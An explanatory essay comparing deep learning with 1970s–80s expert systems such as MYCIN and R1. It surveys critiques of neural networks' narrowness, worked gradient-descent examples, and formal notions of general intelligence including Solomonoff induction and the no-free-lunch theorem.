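# Is deep learning a form of narrow expert system?

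## What is an expert system, and what does it mean to call a neural network one?

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human experts, to problems in one domain, such as diagnosing infections or configuring computers. Researchers built the early examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and large companies adopted them in the 1980s. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and it produced today's image recognisers and language models.

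People write the rules of an expert system, while a training procedure finds the weights of a neural network. Despite this difference, some critics hold that both fail outside the tasks they were built or trained for. Defenders of deep learning answer that it is a method for searching among functions, and that designers can make the range of functions as wide as they want.

### Rules and an engine to apply them

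Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe helped build MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections. Their chapter *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies those rules to a case. One of MYCIN's rules, given in English in an MIT lecture, concludes with a strength of 0.7 that an organism is *Bacteroides* if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, found the rules that could establish it, and asked the physician about the rules' conditions.

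R1, also known as XCON, reasoned in the opposite direction, from the facts of a case towards a result. It configured the VAX-11/780, a computer that Digital Equipment Corporation sold as a collection of parts, about 90 to a typical system. R1 took a customer's order, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine (McDermott, 1980, *R1*). By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

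A longer report by McDermott (1980), also titled *R1*, translates one of the rules into English. It concerns the massbus, a channel that connects disk and tape drives to the rest of the computer. The rule assigns a disk drive to a massbus when six conditions hold:

- the current subtask is distributing devices among massbuses;
- a single-port disk drive has no massbus yet;
- no dual-port disk drive lacks one;
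- R1 has worked out how many devices each massbus should support;
- some massbus already has a disk drive and should take more;
- R1 has worked out which type of cable the connection needs.

Suppose an order has two single-port drives left over, A and B, and one massbus with room for both. R1 keeps these facts in a working memory. The inference engine compares the conditions of its rules with that memory and finds that this rule matches twice, once for A and once for B. It then has to choose one match to carry out. If one match uses all the facts that another uses, plus others, the engine chooses it because it is more specific. Here neither match is more specific, so the engine can choose either. Say it chooses A. Working memory now records that A is on the massbus, so on the next cycle the rule matches only for B. When no other rule for the subtask matches, a rule whose only conditions concern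 the subtask itself closes it, and R1 goes on to the next subtask. A cycle took about 150 milliseconds, and configuring an order took about a thousand cycles.

The condition about dual-port drives is there because they should come before single-port drives on the massbus. The engine doesn't contain this fact, so McDermott had to get it, like the rest, from manuals and engineers. He found that much of what he needed "was not written down anywhere". He spent five or six days being tutored, read two manuals repeatedly, and after about four months had a version with fewer than 200 rules about the domain, which could handle the simplest orders. For another four months, experts pointed out mistakes in its output. McDermott would find the rule responsible and either change it or split it in two, so that R1 could distinguish two situations it had been treating as one. By June 1980, R1 had 772 rules,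 480 of them about configuration.

One standard complaint about expert systems was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the cost and difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into explicit rules. The other was brittleness, meaning that the systems failed sharply on cases at or beyond the edge of what they were built for. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists both among the reasons expert systems fell out of favour.

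### A function with adjustable parameters

A neural network acquires its knowledge differently from an expert system, as a check on an order for a VAX computer shows. Some tape drives are masters and others are slaves, and a master can control at most seven slaves, so an order with one master and eight slaves is faulty. For an expert system, an engineer states this limit and a programmer writes a rule that flags any order with more than seven slaves per master.

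A network gets no such statement. It gets past orders, each of which an engineer has marked as sound or faulty. The simplest possible network for the job has a single unit, which takes the number of slaves *s* and the number of masters *m* and computes a score:

*z* = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*m* + *b*

It then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which is its estimate of the probability that the order is faulty. The numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are the parameters. If they are 1, −7 and −0.5, the score is positive exactly when the slaves exceed seven times the masters, so the unit reproduces the engineer's rule.

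Training arrives at such numbers by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that most reduces error. A common measure of error for a yes-or-no task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. For this unit, the slope of that error with respect to each weight is the estimate minus the correct answer (1 for faulty, 0 for sound), times the input that the weight multiplies. For *b*, the input counts as 1.

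Training starts with all three parameters at zero, so every order gets a probability of 0.5. The faulty order with eight slaves and one master should get 1. The slopes are (0.5 − 1) × 8 = −4 for *w*₁ and −0.5 for each of the others. Moving against the slope with a step size of 0.01 changes the parameters to 0.04, 0.005 and 0.005, which raises the estimate for that order from 0.5 to 0.58. The next order is sound, with seven slaves and one master. The unit gives it 0.57, which is far too high, and the same calculation brings *w*₁ back almost to zero and pushes *w*₂ slightly below it. Each step is crude, but over many orders on both sides of the limit, with varying numbers of masters, the two weights drift towards a ratio of 1 to −7. This method, which uses one or a few examples at a time, is called stochastic gradient descent.

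The procedure works only if the function is differentiable, which means that it changes smoothly enough with its parameters for a gradient to show how to adjust them. The engineer's original rule fails this test because changing the limit from 7 to 7.01 leaves the verdict on almost every order unchanged, so the error has no slope to follow. The squeezing function replaces the jump from "sound" to "faulty" with a steep but continuous rise. Keras' *The limitations of deep learning*, from the blog of a widely used deep-learning library, treats this requirement as a key feature of the whole method. The function doesn't have to be perfectly smooth. Many networks use an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the single corner in its graph does no harm in practice.

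A function class is the set of input-output functions that a learner can produce by setting its parameters. The single unit's class contains every function that separates sound from faulty orders with one straight line on a chart of slaves against masters, including the tape-drive limit. R1 also checked that the parts of an order had compatible voltages, and a single unit cannot represent this check. Suppose an order has two parts, each of which runs on either 120 or 240 volts, and is faulty if the voltages differ. If the four possible orders are plotted as the corners of a square, the two faulty ones are diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line separates them from the two sound ones. More data and training cannot help, because no setting of the unit's three parameters produces the function.

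The solution is to use a different class of functions. If the voltages are coded as *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, a layer of two units can compute *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*, replacing negative results with zero. The sum of their outputs is 1 when the voltages differ and 0 when they are the same. Deep networks stack many such layers. *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (Davis, 2024) describes them as a sequence of affine transformations (weighted sums plus a constant) with nonlinear functions in between. Training still requires the slope of the error for every parameter, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, as Edge's *Differentiable Programming* explains.

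### The charge and the reply

The most literal version of the charge is that a neural network is an expert system. In *The Machine Learning as an Expert System*, a post of a few lines, Jadhav proposes that machine learning, including deep learning, is a rule-based expert system "of a special kind". He asks readers for earlier statements of the view but gives no argument for it. The proposal is weak as an account of the mechanism, because the trained tape-drive unit has three numbers and no list of conditions, and no expert supplied the limit.

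A better version compares how the two kinds of system improve. R1 improved when an expert noticed a mistake and McDermott repaired a rule. A network improves, according to Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, when its makers collect more labelled examples of the cases it gets wrong. In both, people add competence piece by piece, and on this view the system has no competence beyond what they have supplied. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, observes that developers refine many large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, on answers written by experts. The possible questions are endless, so there is always a long tail that the experts have not covered, and he says that a model that had seemed very clever can produce nonsense on those questions. He does not mention expert systems, but their critics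 made much the same complaint. The *Future of AI* chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* adds that a model can fail again on a question developers have already patched if the wording changes slightly.

How far the comparison holds depends on where the training signal comes from. LeCun's long tail concerns answers that experts have to write, but he notes that a computer can run or check a model's output when it is a program or a mathematical proof. The model can then train on problems without being given solutions, and R1 had no equivalent to this kind of training.

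The reply begins by saying that deep learning is a way of finding a system, rather than a system itself. In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy contrasts it with ordinary programming, where the programmer's code specifies a single point in the space of possible programs. In deep learning, the designer states a goal, such as agreement with a set of examples, and chooses an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. The architecture defines a region of program space, and gradient descent searches that region for a program that works. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* similarly describes machine learning in general as a choice of model class and optimisation method. If a trained network turns out to be narrow, then, the cause is a particular class, dataset or goal, and the designer can choose others. The single unit could not compare voltages, but a network with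 two more units could. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation.

This reply seems to have no single original source. It appears in Karpathy's essay and in *Differentiable Programming*, which proposes a new style of programming where the programmer sketches a structure and leaves the details to the optimiser. The LessWrong essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* makes an ambitious version of the argument, that deep learning succeeds because it searches, with a feasible amount of computation, for simple algorithms that explain the data. Its author presents this as a hypothesis and suspects that many people have reached it independently.

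The wide range of programs a neural network can represent cannot be what separates deep learning from expert systems, because expert systems had a general form too. If-then rules that read and write a memory can express any computation, given enough memory. In the 1980s companies sold inference engines with empty rule bases, known as shells, for customers to fill with their own knowledge. The shells were not a viable business. As Senator recounts, the market wanted systems with the domain knowledge already in them, because acquiring and representing that knowledge was the major cost. If there is a difference that matters, it lies in the search, which fills in the network's parameters without anyone having to state the rules.

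### Four things "narrow" can mean

People who call neural networks narrow may be making any of four claims. The next sections are about the history of this criticism and what would make a learned function general, and the sections after those cover the four claims in this order.

1. The function class is too small. No setting of the parameters gives the function that the task requires, as with the single unit and the voltages.

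2. Training cannot find the general members of the class. A suitable setting exists, but gradient descent does not reach it from the starting point and the data available, or would take impossibly long.

3. Trained networks hold only many special rules. Suppose that every order in the training data has one or two master drives. A large network could fit them all by learning the ratio of seven to one. It could also fit them by learning two separate limits, seven slaves for one master and fourteen for two. On the training orders the two solutions give identical answers.

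4. Trained networks fail on unfamiliar problems. An order with three masters and twenty slaves is sound, since the limit is twenty-one. A network that has learned the ratio will pass it. For a network with two separate limits, the answer depends on whatever its parameters happen to produce for three masters.

The reply directly addresses the claim about the size of the function class, but it does much less to answer the other claims. Widening the class can even make them more pressing. The single unit could not represent two separate limits, whereas a large network can represent both solutions, so something other than the fit to the training data has to decide between them. A store of special rules also does not always lead to failure. R1 was such a store, and it served Digital well as long as the orders resembled the ones its rules covered.

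## How did the charge of narrowness pass from expert systems to neural networks?

Expert systems were narrow on purpose. In the 1950s and 1960s, many AI researchers looked for methods of reasoning that would work on any problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, for example, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and searched for steps that would reduce the difference. It could solve small puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between three pegs.

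Researchers hoped that methods like this would scale to real problems. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) explain that the methods rarely did, because the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a player has 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million of six.

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, concluded that a program needed knowledge of its subject more than a better way to search. A chemist identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of its fragments, dismisses most possible structures at once because she knows which fragments go with which structures. Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford wrote such knowledge into DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems. This made DENDRAL specialised, since knowledge of mass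 spectra is useless for treating infections.

### What the rules left out

Expert systems worked on constrained tasks, and companies then tried them on harder ones such as medical diagnosis. Koch and Peterson retell the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's story of a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule linking those diseases to the patient's sex. Roger Schank, a prominent language researcher, considered this kind of flaw fatal because the systems could not generalise and people had to encode every relationship by hand. One more rule would have fixed that mistake, but critics disagreed about whether adding rules could ever be enough.

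John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used MYCIN as his example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would clear the bacteria, but the disease would kill the patient first. MYCIN had no representation of death or of events that unfold over time, so the physician had to notice the problem. McCarthy wanted researchers to express common sense in formal logic. He objected to what the rules covered but not to writing knowledge down.

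The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that people follow rules mainly while they are learning. A beginner at driving changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation, which resembles others she has met. When a knowledge engineer asks an expert for rules, the expert falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner, and a program that applies them will not reach his level. If this is right, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck arose partly because the rules the engineer wanted did not exist, and not only because interviews were slow. R1 is a counterexample in one domain, since McDermott did extract rules good enough to configure real orders. The argument is stronger for skills such as recognising a face, where people can hardly state any rules.

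The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a milder claim, that we can know more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins, who developed this idea of tacit knowledge, studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and none succeeded from written instructions alone. This finding does not rule out that a machine could learn tacit knowledge from examples of experts' work.

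Douglas Lenat shared McCarthy's diagnosis, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that manuals and textbooks leave out because readers already have it. He reasoned that an expert system fails just outside its subject because it has no general knowledge to fall back on. He expected that other systems could draw on Cyc's knowledge once there was enough of it, and that Cyc would eventually learn by reading. Lenat's staff entered millions of assertions over the following decades, but when he died in 2023 the project still relied heavily on knowledge that people had written by hand.

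### Neural networks as the cure

A neural network learns from examples, so no one has to interview an expert. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated such learning in the late 1950s with the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert belonged to the rival symbolic camp, which built programs from explicit symbols and rules. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks of this type cannot compute certain simple functions.

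In the usual telling, the proofs stopped research on neural networks until the 1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train networks with more layers. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) calls this kind of account the official history. Olazaran, a sociologist, interviewed people involved in the dispute and found that researchers in the area interpreted *Perceptrons* in quite different ways. The official reading was that progress was impossible and the field had to abandon the approach. Olazaran attributes this reading's success to the rise of symbolic AI, which had acquired its own authority structure and system for allocating money. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the official history changed again. Papert (1988) complained that the new version gave him a part in a "romantic story" that added to the excitement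 around connectionism, another name for the neural-network approach.

People still repeat the official history. Koch and Peterson themselves write that the movement was dead for decades after *Perceptrons*, although by their own dates the gap lasted 18 years. The episode is also a warning for the present question, because people treated a proof about one small class of functions as a verdict on neural networks in general.

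In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write as social historians of science and technology and treat the whole history of AI as a rivalry between the symbolic and connectionist camps. They describe a long period in which the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists. They attribute the later reversal to large datasets and growing computing power, which let researchers return to the adaptive machines of cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback, and use them to pursue the goals of symbolic AI.

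Critics called neural networks narrow almost as soon as interest in them revived. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers welcomed networks as a way to get skill without rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples can be extended in many ways, so a network would have to share people's sense of which way is natural. The brothers suspected this might take something close to a human brain. In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks do not guarantee systematic thought. A network could handle "John loves Mary" but fail on "Mary loves John", whereas a person who understands the first sentence also understands the second.

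These arguments had little influence on which methods spread, because the field had begun to choose between methods by competition. In 1985 a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed giving the grant for speech recognition to whichever team transcribed unseen recordings most accurately. In the first contest, in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical model from the company BBN. According to Koch and Peterson, who interviewed people from DARPA and BBN, the statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next. It was a hidden Markov model, not a neural network, but like a neural network it got its parameters from data.

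Such contests grew into benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as the combination of a prediction problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a measure of success, and a public ranking. It credits DARPA's authority and resources with helping to move AI research from symbolic methods to machine learning. Neural networks had their own decisive win in 2012, when AlexNet beat every rival on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network from 1989. It differed mainly in having 60 million parameters instead of 10,000 and in being trained on graphics chips.

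### The charge against deep learning

Between May 2017 and January 2018, three researchers published critiques of deep learning, by then the dominant method. François Chollet, who created the Keras library, posted his on the Keras blog. Gradient descent requires smoothness, he explains, so the whole network must be one continuous transformation of its input. Training can find a useful transformation only if its examples densely cover the range of inputs. He argues that most programs do not have this form. He concludes that networks achieve only "local generalization", so their answers stop making sense when inputs differ even slightly from the training data. People are capable of "extreme generalization" and can handle new situations with little or no new data. For example, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, whereas engineers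 work out the physics and need only a few.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference from continuity to a limit on what networks can represent. A continuous function can rise steeply enough to act as a yes-or-no rule, as in the tape-drive example. Chollet partly allows for this by adding that a suitable network may exist but be too large or impossible to learn. He also said that no amount of data would enable deep learning to write software from a product manager's description, but language models now do such work routinely.

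In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) compares deep learning with expert systems. In the 1980s, he was in the last class of a Stanford master's degree that devoted its second year to building an expert system. He describes both expert systems and neural networks as ways to build a function from inputs to outputs. He contrasts the "function-based" approach of neural networks with a "model-based" one, which represents how something works and reasons about it. He illustrates the difference with an example from Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal reasoning. When a road is closed, a list of turns is useless, but a driver with a map can find another route.

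Darwiche grants that networks can capture any relationship between inputs and outputs, and says that textbooks have explained this for decades. He considers it still open which tasks have functions simple enough to fit in a network of practical size and to be estimated from available data. Object recognition in some kinds of image turned out to be one such task. He writes that the expert-system boom ended once people could identify the class of problems that suited rules and saw how far it fell short of the field's ambitions. He thought nobody yet knew the limits of the equivalent class for neural networks.

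He adds that part of the apparent progress came from easier standards. Early machine translation researchers measured how far a system fell short of perfect accuracy, because a mistranslation could cause a political crisis, but someone reading a foreign web page is happy with anything better than nothing.

The comparison with a list of turns assumes that a function has a bounded size, so it cannot contain a response to every possible road closure. This describes a network that maps an image to a label in a single pass fairly well. It fits less well when a language model writes out intermediate steps and can use more of them on a harder problem. A function fitted to data could also contain something like a map.

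Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, also accepts that networks can in principle represent any finite mapping, given infinite data. Real data are finite, so a network has to generalise. He distinguishes two ways of doing this: interpolating between known examples and extrapolating beyond them. His central claim is that networks interpolate well but have no general way to extrapolate.

For evidence, he returns to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers for training. The networks correctly copied those numbers and some even numbers he had left out, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would output 14.

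This follows from the slope formula in the tape-drive example, where each weight's slope has its input as a factor. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the slope for any weight on that digit is also 0, and training never changes that weight. The correct output for the last digit is always 0 too, so training drives that output towards 0 for every number. In binary, 15 is 1111, and changing the last digit to 0 gives 1110, which is 14. Marcus found that adding units and layers made no difference.

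The network could copy every digit with the right weights, but training didn't find them. The data gave no reason to prefer those weights, because "copy everything except the last digit, which is 0" fits the even numbers equally well. People extend the pattern to odd numbers because they expect a rule to apply to all numbers alike. Marcus notes that convolution builds one such assumption into a network by applying the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A convolutional network can therefore recognise an object wherever it appears, but convolution doesn't help with other kinds of novelty.

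He supports the claim with results from larger systems. When other researchers moved the paddle slightly in the video game Breakout, or put a wall in the middle of the screen, a system trained on the original version failed. Another team added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. These results are better evidence about deep learning in 2017 than the 1997 networks are, though the systems tested were far smaller than today's.

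Marcus does not mention expert systems in this argument, and one of his ten complaints would not apply to them. He says that deep-learning researchers deliberately leave out what people already know. One group, for instance, trained a network to predict how towers of blocks fall without giving it any of Newton's laws. The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, contained little except existing human knowledge. Critics fault both technologies for how they behave at the limits of what they were programmed or trained to handle. Marcus recalls that a British government report by James Lighthill had already found AI too brittle and too narrow in 1973, before the expert-system boom began.

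### The case for general learners

David Dalrymple had anticipated the comparison in his essay on differentiable programming, which Edge published in January 2016. He conceded that deep learning might look like a passing fad in the vein of expert systems, but argued that it rests on two lasting ideas, backpropagation and weight-tying. Weight-tying means that a network uses the same component in several places and training keeps the copies identical. Because the component has to work in all of those places, it cannot specialise in one and learns something more generally useful. Dalrymple compared this with writing a function once in a program and calling it wherever it is needed.

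This is a good argument that the technique will last, but a weaker one that the resulting systems are general. Someone has to decide which components the network should share, and that decision builds in knowledge about the problem. *What Is Differentiable Programming?* (2019), from the machine-learning software library Flux, openly describes convolutional networks as an automatically tuned version of what image-processing experts used to write by hand. Darwiche had made a similar point at a 2017 workshop. When deep-learning researchers told him that their networks learned representations, he replied that choosing an architecture for each task was "function engineering". On either description, the design still contains some of the expert's knowledge, although the expert no longer has to spell out the details.

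Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, goes further and claims that very little built-in knowledge is necessary. Cannell argues that the brain is mostly a general learner and that experience determines what each part does. He opposes a theory from evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each evolved to solve one problem. In one experiment, surgeons redirected the visual nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to process images. Some blind people have learned to navigate by echoes using brain regions that normally serve vision. If one learning procedure can produce such different skills in a brain, Cannell reasons, a simple learning algorithm with enough computing power should be able to do the same in a machine. "The data is what matters", he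 writes, because the same universal learner becomes a visual system if it trains on images and a speech recogniser if it trains on speech.

A commenter objected that brain regions specialise in much the same way from person to person, and that damage to one can cause a specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, which often never fully goes away. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys the software on it, so such cases fit both theories. The commenter's doubts about the machines are harder to dismiss. Deep-learning systems of the time needed datasets the size of ImageNet or millions of translated sentences, and their designers had to adapt the architecture and settings to each task. Cannell accepts that practical learning depends on good prior assumptions, though he thinks a few are enough. The rewired ferrets also saw less well than normal ones, which suggests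 that learning did not fully make up for the loss of the original wiring.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion to Feigenbaum's from seventy years of AI research. He argued that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually work better. He named search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power. His examples include chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods outperformed rules. He dates that result to the 1970s rather than to the contests of 1987 and 1988.

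Computers had become much faster since Feigenbaum's day, which changed the premise about computation. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined some 200 million positions per second. At that speed, a machine would need about four seconds to examine the 729 million move sequences that would have been too many for an early computer. But Sutton's lesson leaves open whether a system built on a general method will itself be general. Deep Blue's search method would have worked for many games, but the machine played only chess.

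### Later positions

By 2025 the sides in the debate were less clearly divided. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton questioned whether large language models follow his lesson at all. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on text written by people, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The limit he saw is close to the one critics had seen in expert systems, which contained only the knowledge people had put into them.

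Chollet moved towards combining methods, and in January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory that uses deep learning to guide a search for explicit programs. Marcus argued the same year that the newest language models had improved partly because their makers had added symbolic tools, such as the ability to run code. Darwiche had written in 2018 that the question was how to combine functions with models. Dalrymple went on to lead a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, that aimed to check AI systems' behaviour against explicit models of the world using mathematical proof. None of the four treats larger networks and more data as sufficient or proposes returning to hand-written rules as the main source of competence.

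### Whose definition of "general"?

Each camp tended to define generality in a way that suited the methods it already had. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, finds that hand-written programs were not general and that learned systems are less general than "solvers". A solver, such as a planning program, works out an answer to any problem described in its modelling language. Planning is Geffner's own field, and planners do well by this standard. But somebody still has to write the description, which brings back a form of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Geffner calls for closing the gap between solvers and learners, and does not claim that solvers are enough on their own.

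Marcus's copying test similarly favours conventional programs, which can pass it with one line of code because a variable can stand for any number, odd or even. But people pass it too, so the test isn't only a matter of taste. In experiments by Marcus and his colleagues, seven-month-old infants learned an abstract pattern from two minutes of made-up speech and recognised it in syllables they had never heard.

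Benchmarks favour the learning camp because they measure how accurately a system predicts on new examples that resemble its training data. Neural networks are strongest at this task, and it is where more data and computation help most. Koch and Peterson argue that this advantage narrowed the whole field into a "monoculture". They interviewed 45 people, studied archives, and searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading publication venues for terms associated with five approaches to AI. They found that papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while research on the other approaches stagnated.

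*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises this finding as the rapid fading of the rival methods, which overstates what Koch and Peterson measured. They explain in a note on the data that output on the other approaches stayed roughly constant while the field grew, so the share of those approaches shrank. *Position* (2026) continues the criticism of benchmarks, repeating the charge of monoculture and adding that the choice of test set often determines which method looks best.

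A narrow research culture can still produce broad systems. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the monoculture may be bringing the field closer to its original dream of general AI, because researchers concentrated on commercial tasks and stopped waiting for a theory of the mind.

The two sides have cited the same system as evidence. In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that one learning algorithm, with the same settings throughout, had learned to play 49 Atari video games, many of them at or above human level. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* counts this among the successes of universal learning. Marcus finds that the responses the algorithm learned for Breakout fit a narrow set of familiar circumstances. The algorithm learned all the games, but it trained a separate network for each one.

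## What would make a learned function general?

Both sides could cite the Atari results because one was judging the learning algorithm and the other was judging the networks it trained. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two ways. The first is by whether the system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them. The second is by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important ones. In these terms, DeepMind had a fairly general learning algorithm that produced narrow networks.

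People who call a system general may mean that it performs many tasks, gives correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs, learns new skills efficiently, or could eventually learn anything a computer can compute. A system can have some of these properties without the others.

### Many tasks, unfamiliar inputs and efficient learning

A company in the 1980s could have built a system that performed many tasks by installing MYCIN, R1 and a chess program on the same computer, with a menu to choose between them. Each program would still have failed on the same problems as before. Breadth is more interesting when the same parameters serve many tasks, as in a language model, because training on one task may then improve performance on another.

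Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from the training data. The tape-drive unit with weights of 1 and −7 handles such inputs well. Even if it trained only on orders with one or two masters, it correctly passes an order with 50 masters and 350 slaves and rejects one with 351. But it is still narrow, because it can do nothing else.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence in terms of learning. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system has built in before it starts, experience is the practice or data it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far new situations differ from that experience. Chollet adjusts for these because a designer can always increase a system's skill with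 more built-in knowledge or practice, which makes skill alone weak evidence of intelligence.

R1 had plenty of skill, but all of it came from rules that McDermott wrote, and it learned nothing from the orders it processed. The Atari algorithm started with almost no knowledge of any game and had to play a great deal to learn. Chollet's engineers, who work out the physics and land a rocket after a few attempts, learn far more efficiently than either.

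Goldfeder and colleagues propose a similar goal, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any human task and can also learn useful tasks beyond human abilities. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, which they consider easier to assess than its performance on an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring speed also requires choosing tasks, and the paper leaves open which tasks count as useful.

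### Universality in the limit

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence that a computer program can generate. His method considers every program whose output agrees with the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. For each possible next symbol, it adds up the weights of the programs that output that symbol, then predicts the symbol with the largest total.

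Suppose the data are 010101. One program repeats "01" forever, so it predicts 0 next. Another prints 010101 and then only 1s, so it predicts 1. If the programs are 12 and 17 bits long, the shorter one has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the other.

This method, called Solomonoff induction, makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, even if the sequence runs forever. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight, because they predicted the same wrong symbol. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated. If it is *K* bits long, its weight of 2^(−*K*) always remains, so the method can make at most *K* mistakes.

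Solomonoff induction is universal in theory, but no computer can carry it out. The computer would have to consider infinitely many programs and identify the ones that will never produce another symbol, which no general procedure can do. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) presents Solomonoff induction as an ideal learning system that combines the largest possible function class with a strong preference for simplicity.

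Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) extended the idea from prediction to action in *Universal Intelligence*. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), with one term for each *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total is never more than 1.
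- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's score.

A program that plays perfect chess but can do nothing else gets almost all its score from one term. An agent that does moderately well in thousands of environments as simple as chess can easily score higher.

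Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because no agent with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. This rules out a perfect score, but the formula can still rank imperfect agents. They also say that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability. But ability under this definition requires some adaptability, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to learn from the rewards. The practical objections are stronger. Nobody can compute *K* in general, and its value depends on the programming language. A language with a single command for chess would make chess count far more than other games.

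### Why every learner needs a bias

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of the no-free-lunch theorem. If we average over all possible target functions, no learner beats another on inputs it has not seen. For yes-or-no questions, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on those inputs.

Suppose a function gives a 0 or 1 for each of the eight possible strings of three bits. Two learners have seen the six inputs from 000 to 101, and the answer always matched the last bit. They now have to label 110 and 111. One learner continues the pattern and answers 0 and 1, while the other reverses it and answers 1 and 0. Four functions fit the training data, and the learners score as follows.

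| Correct labels for 110 and 111 | Learner that continues the pattern | Contrary learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 right | 1 right |
| 0, 1 | 2 right | 0 right |
| 1, 0 | 0 right | 2 right |
| 1, 1 | 1 right | 1 right |

Each learner gets four of the eight answers right. Any other pair of guesses would do equally well, because each input has the label 1 in two of the four rows. The same holds for any six training labels, so the average over all 256 functions of three bits is 50 per cent.

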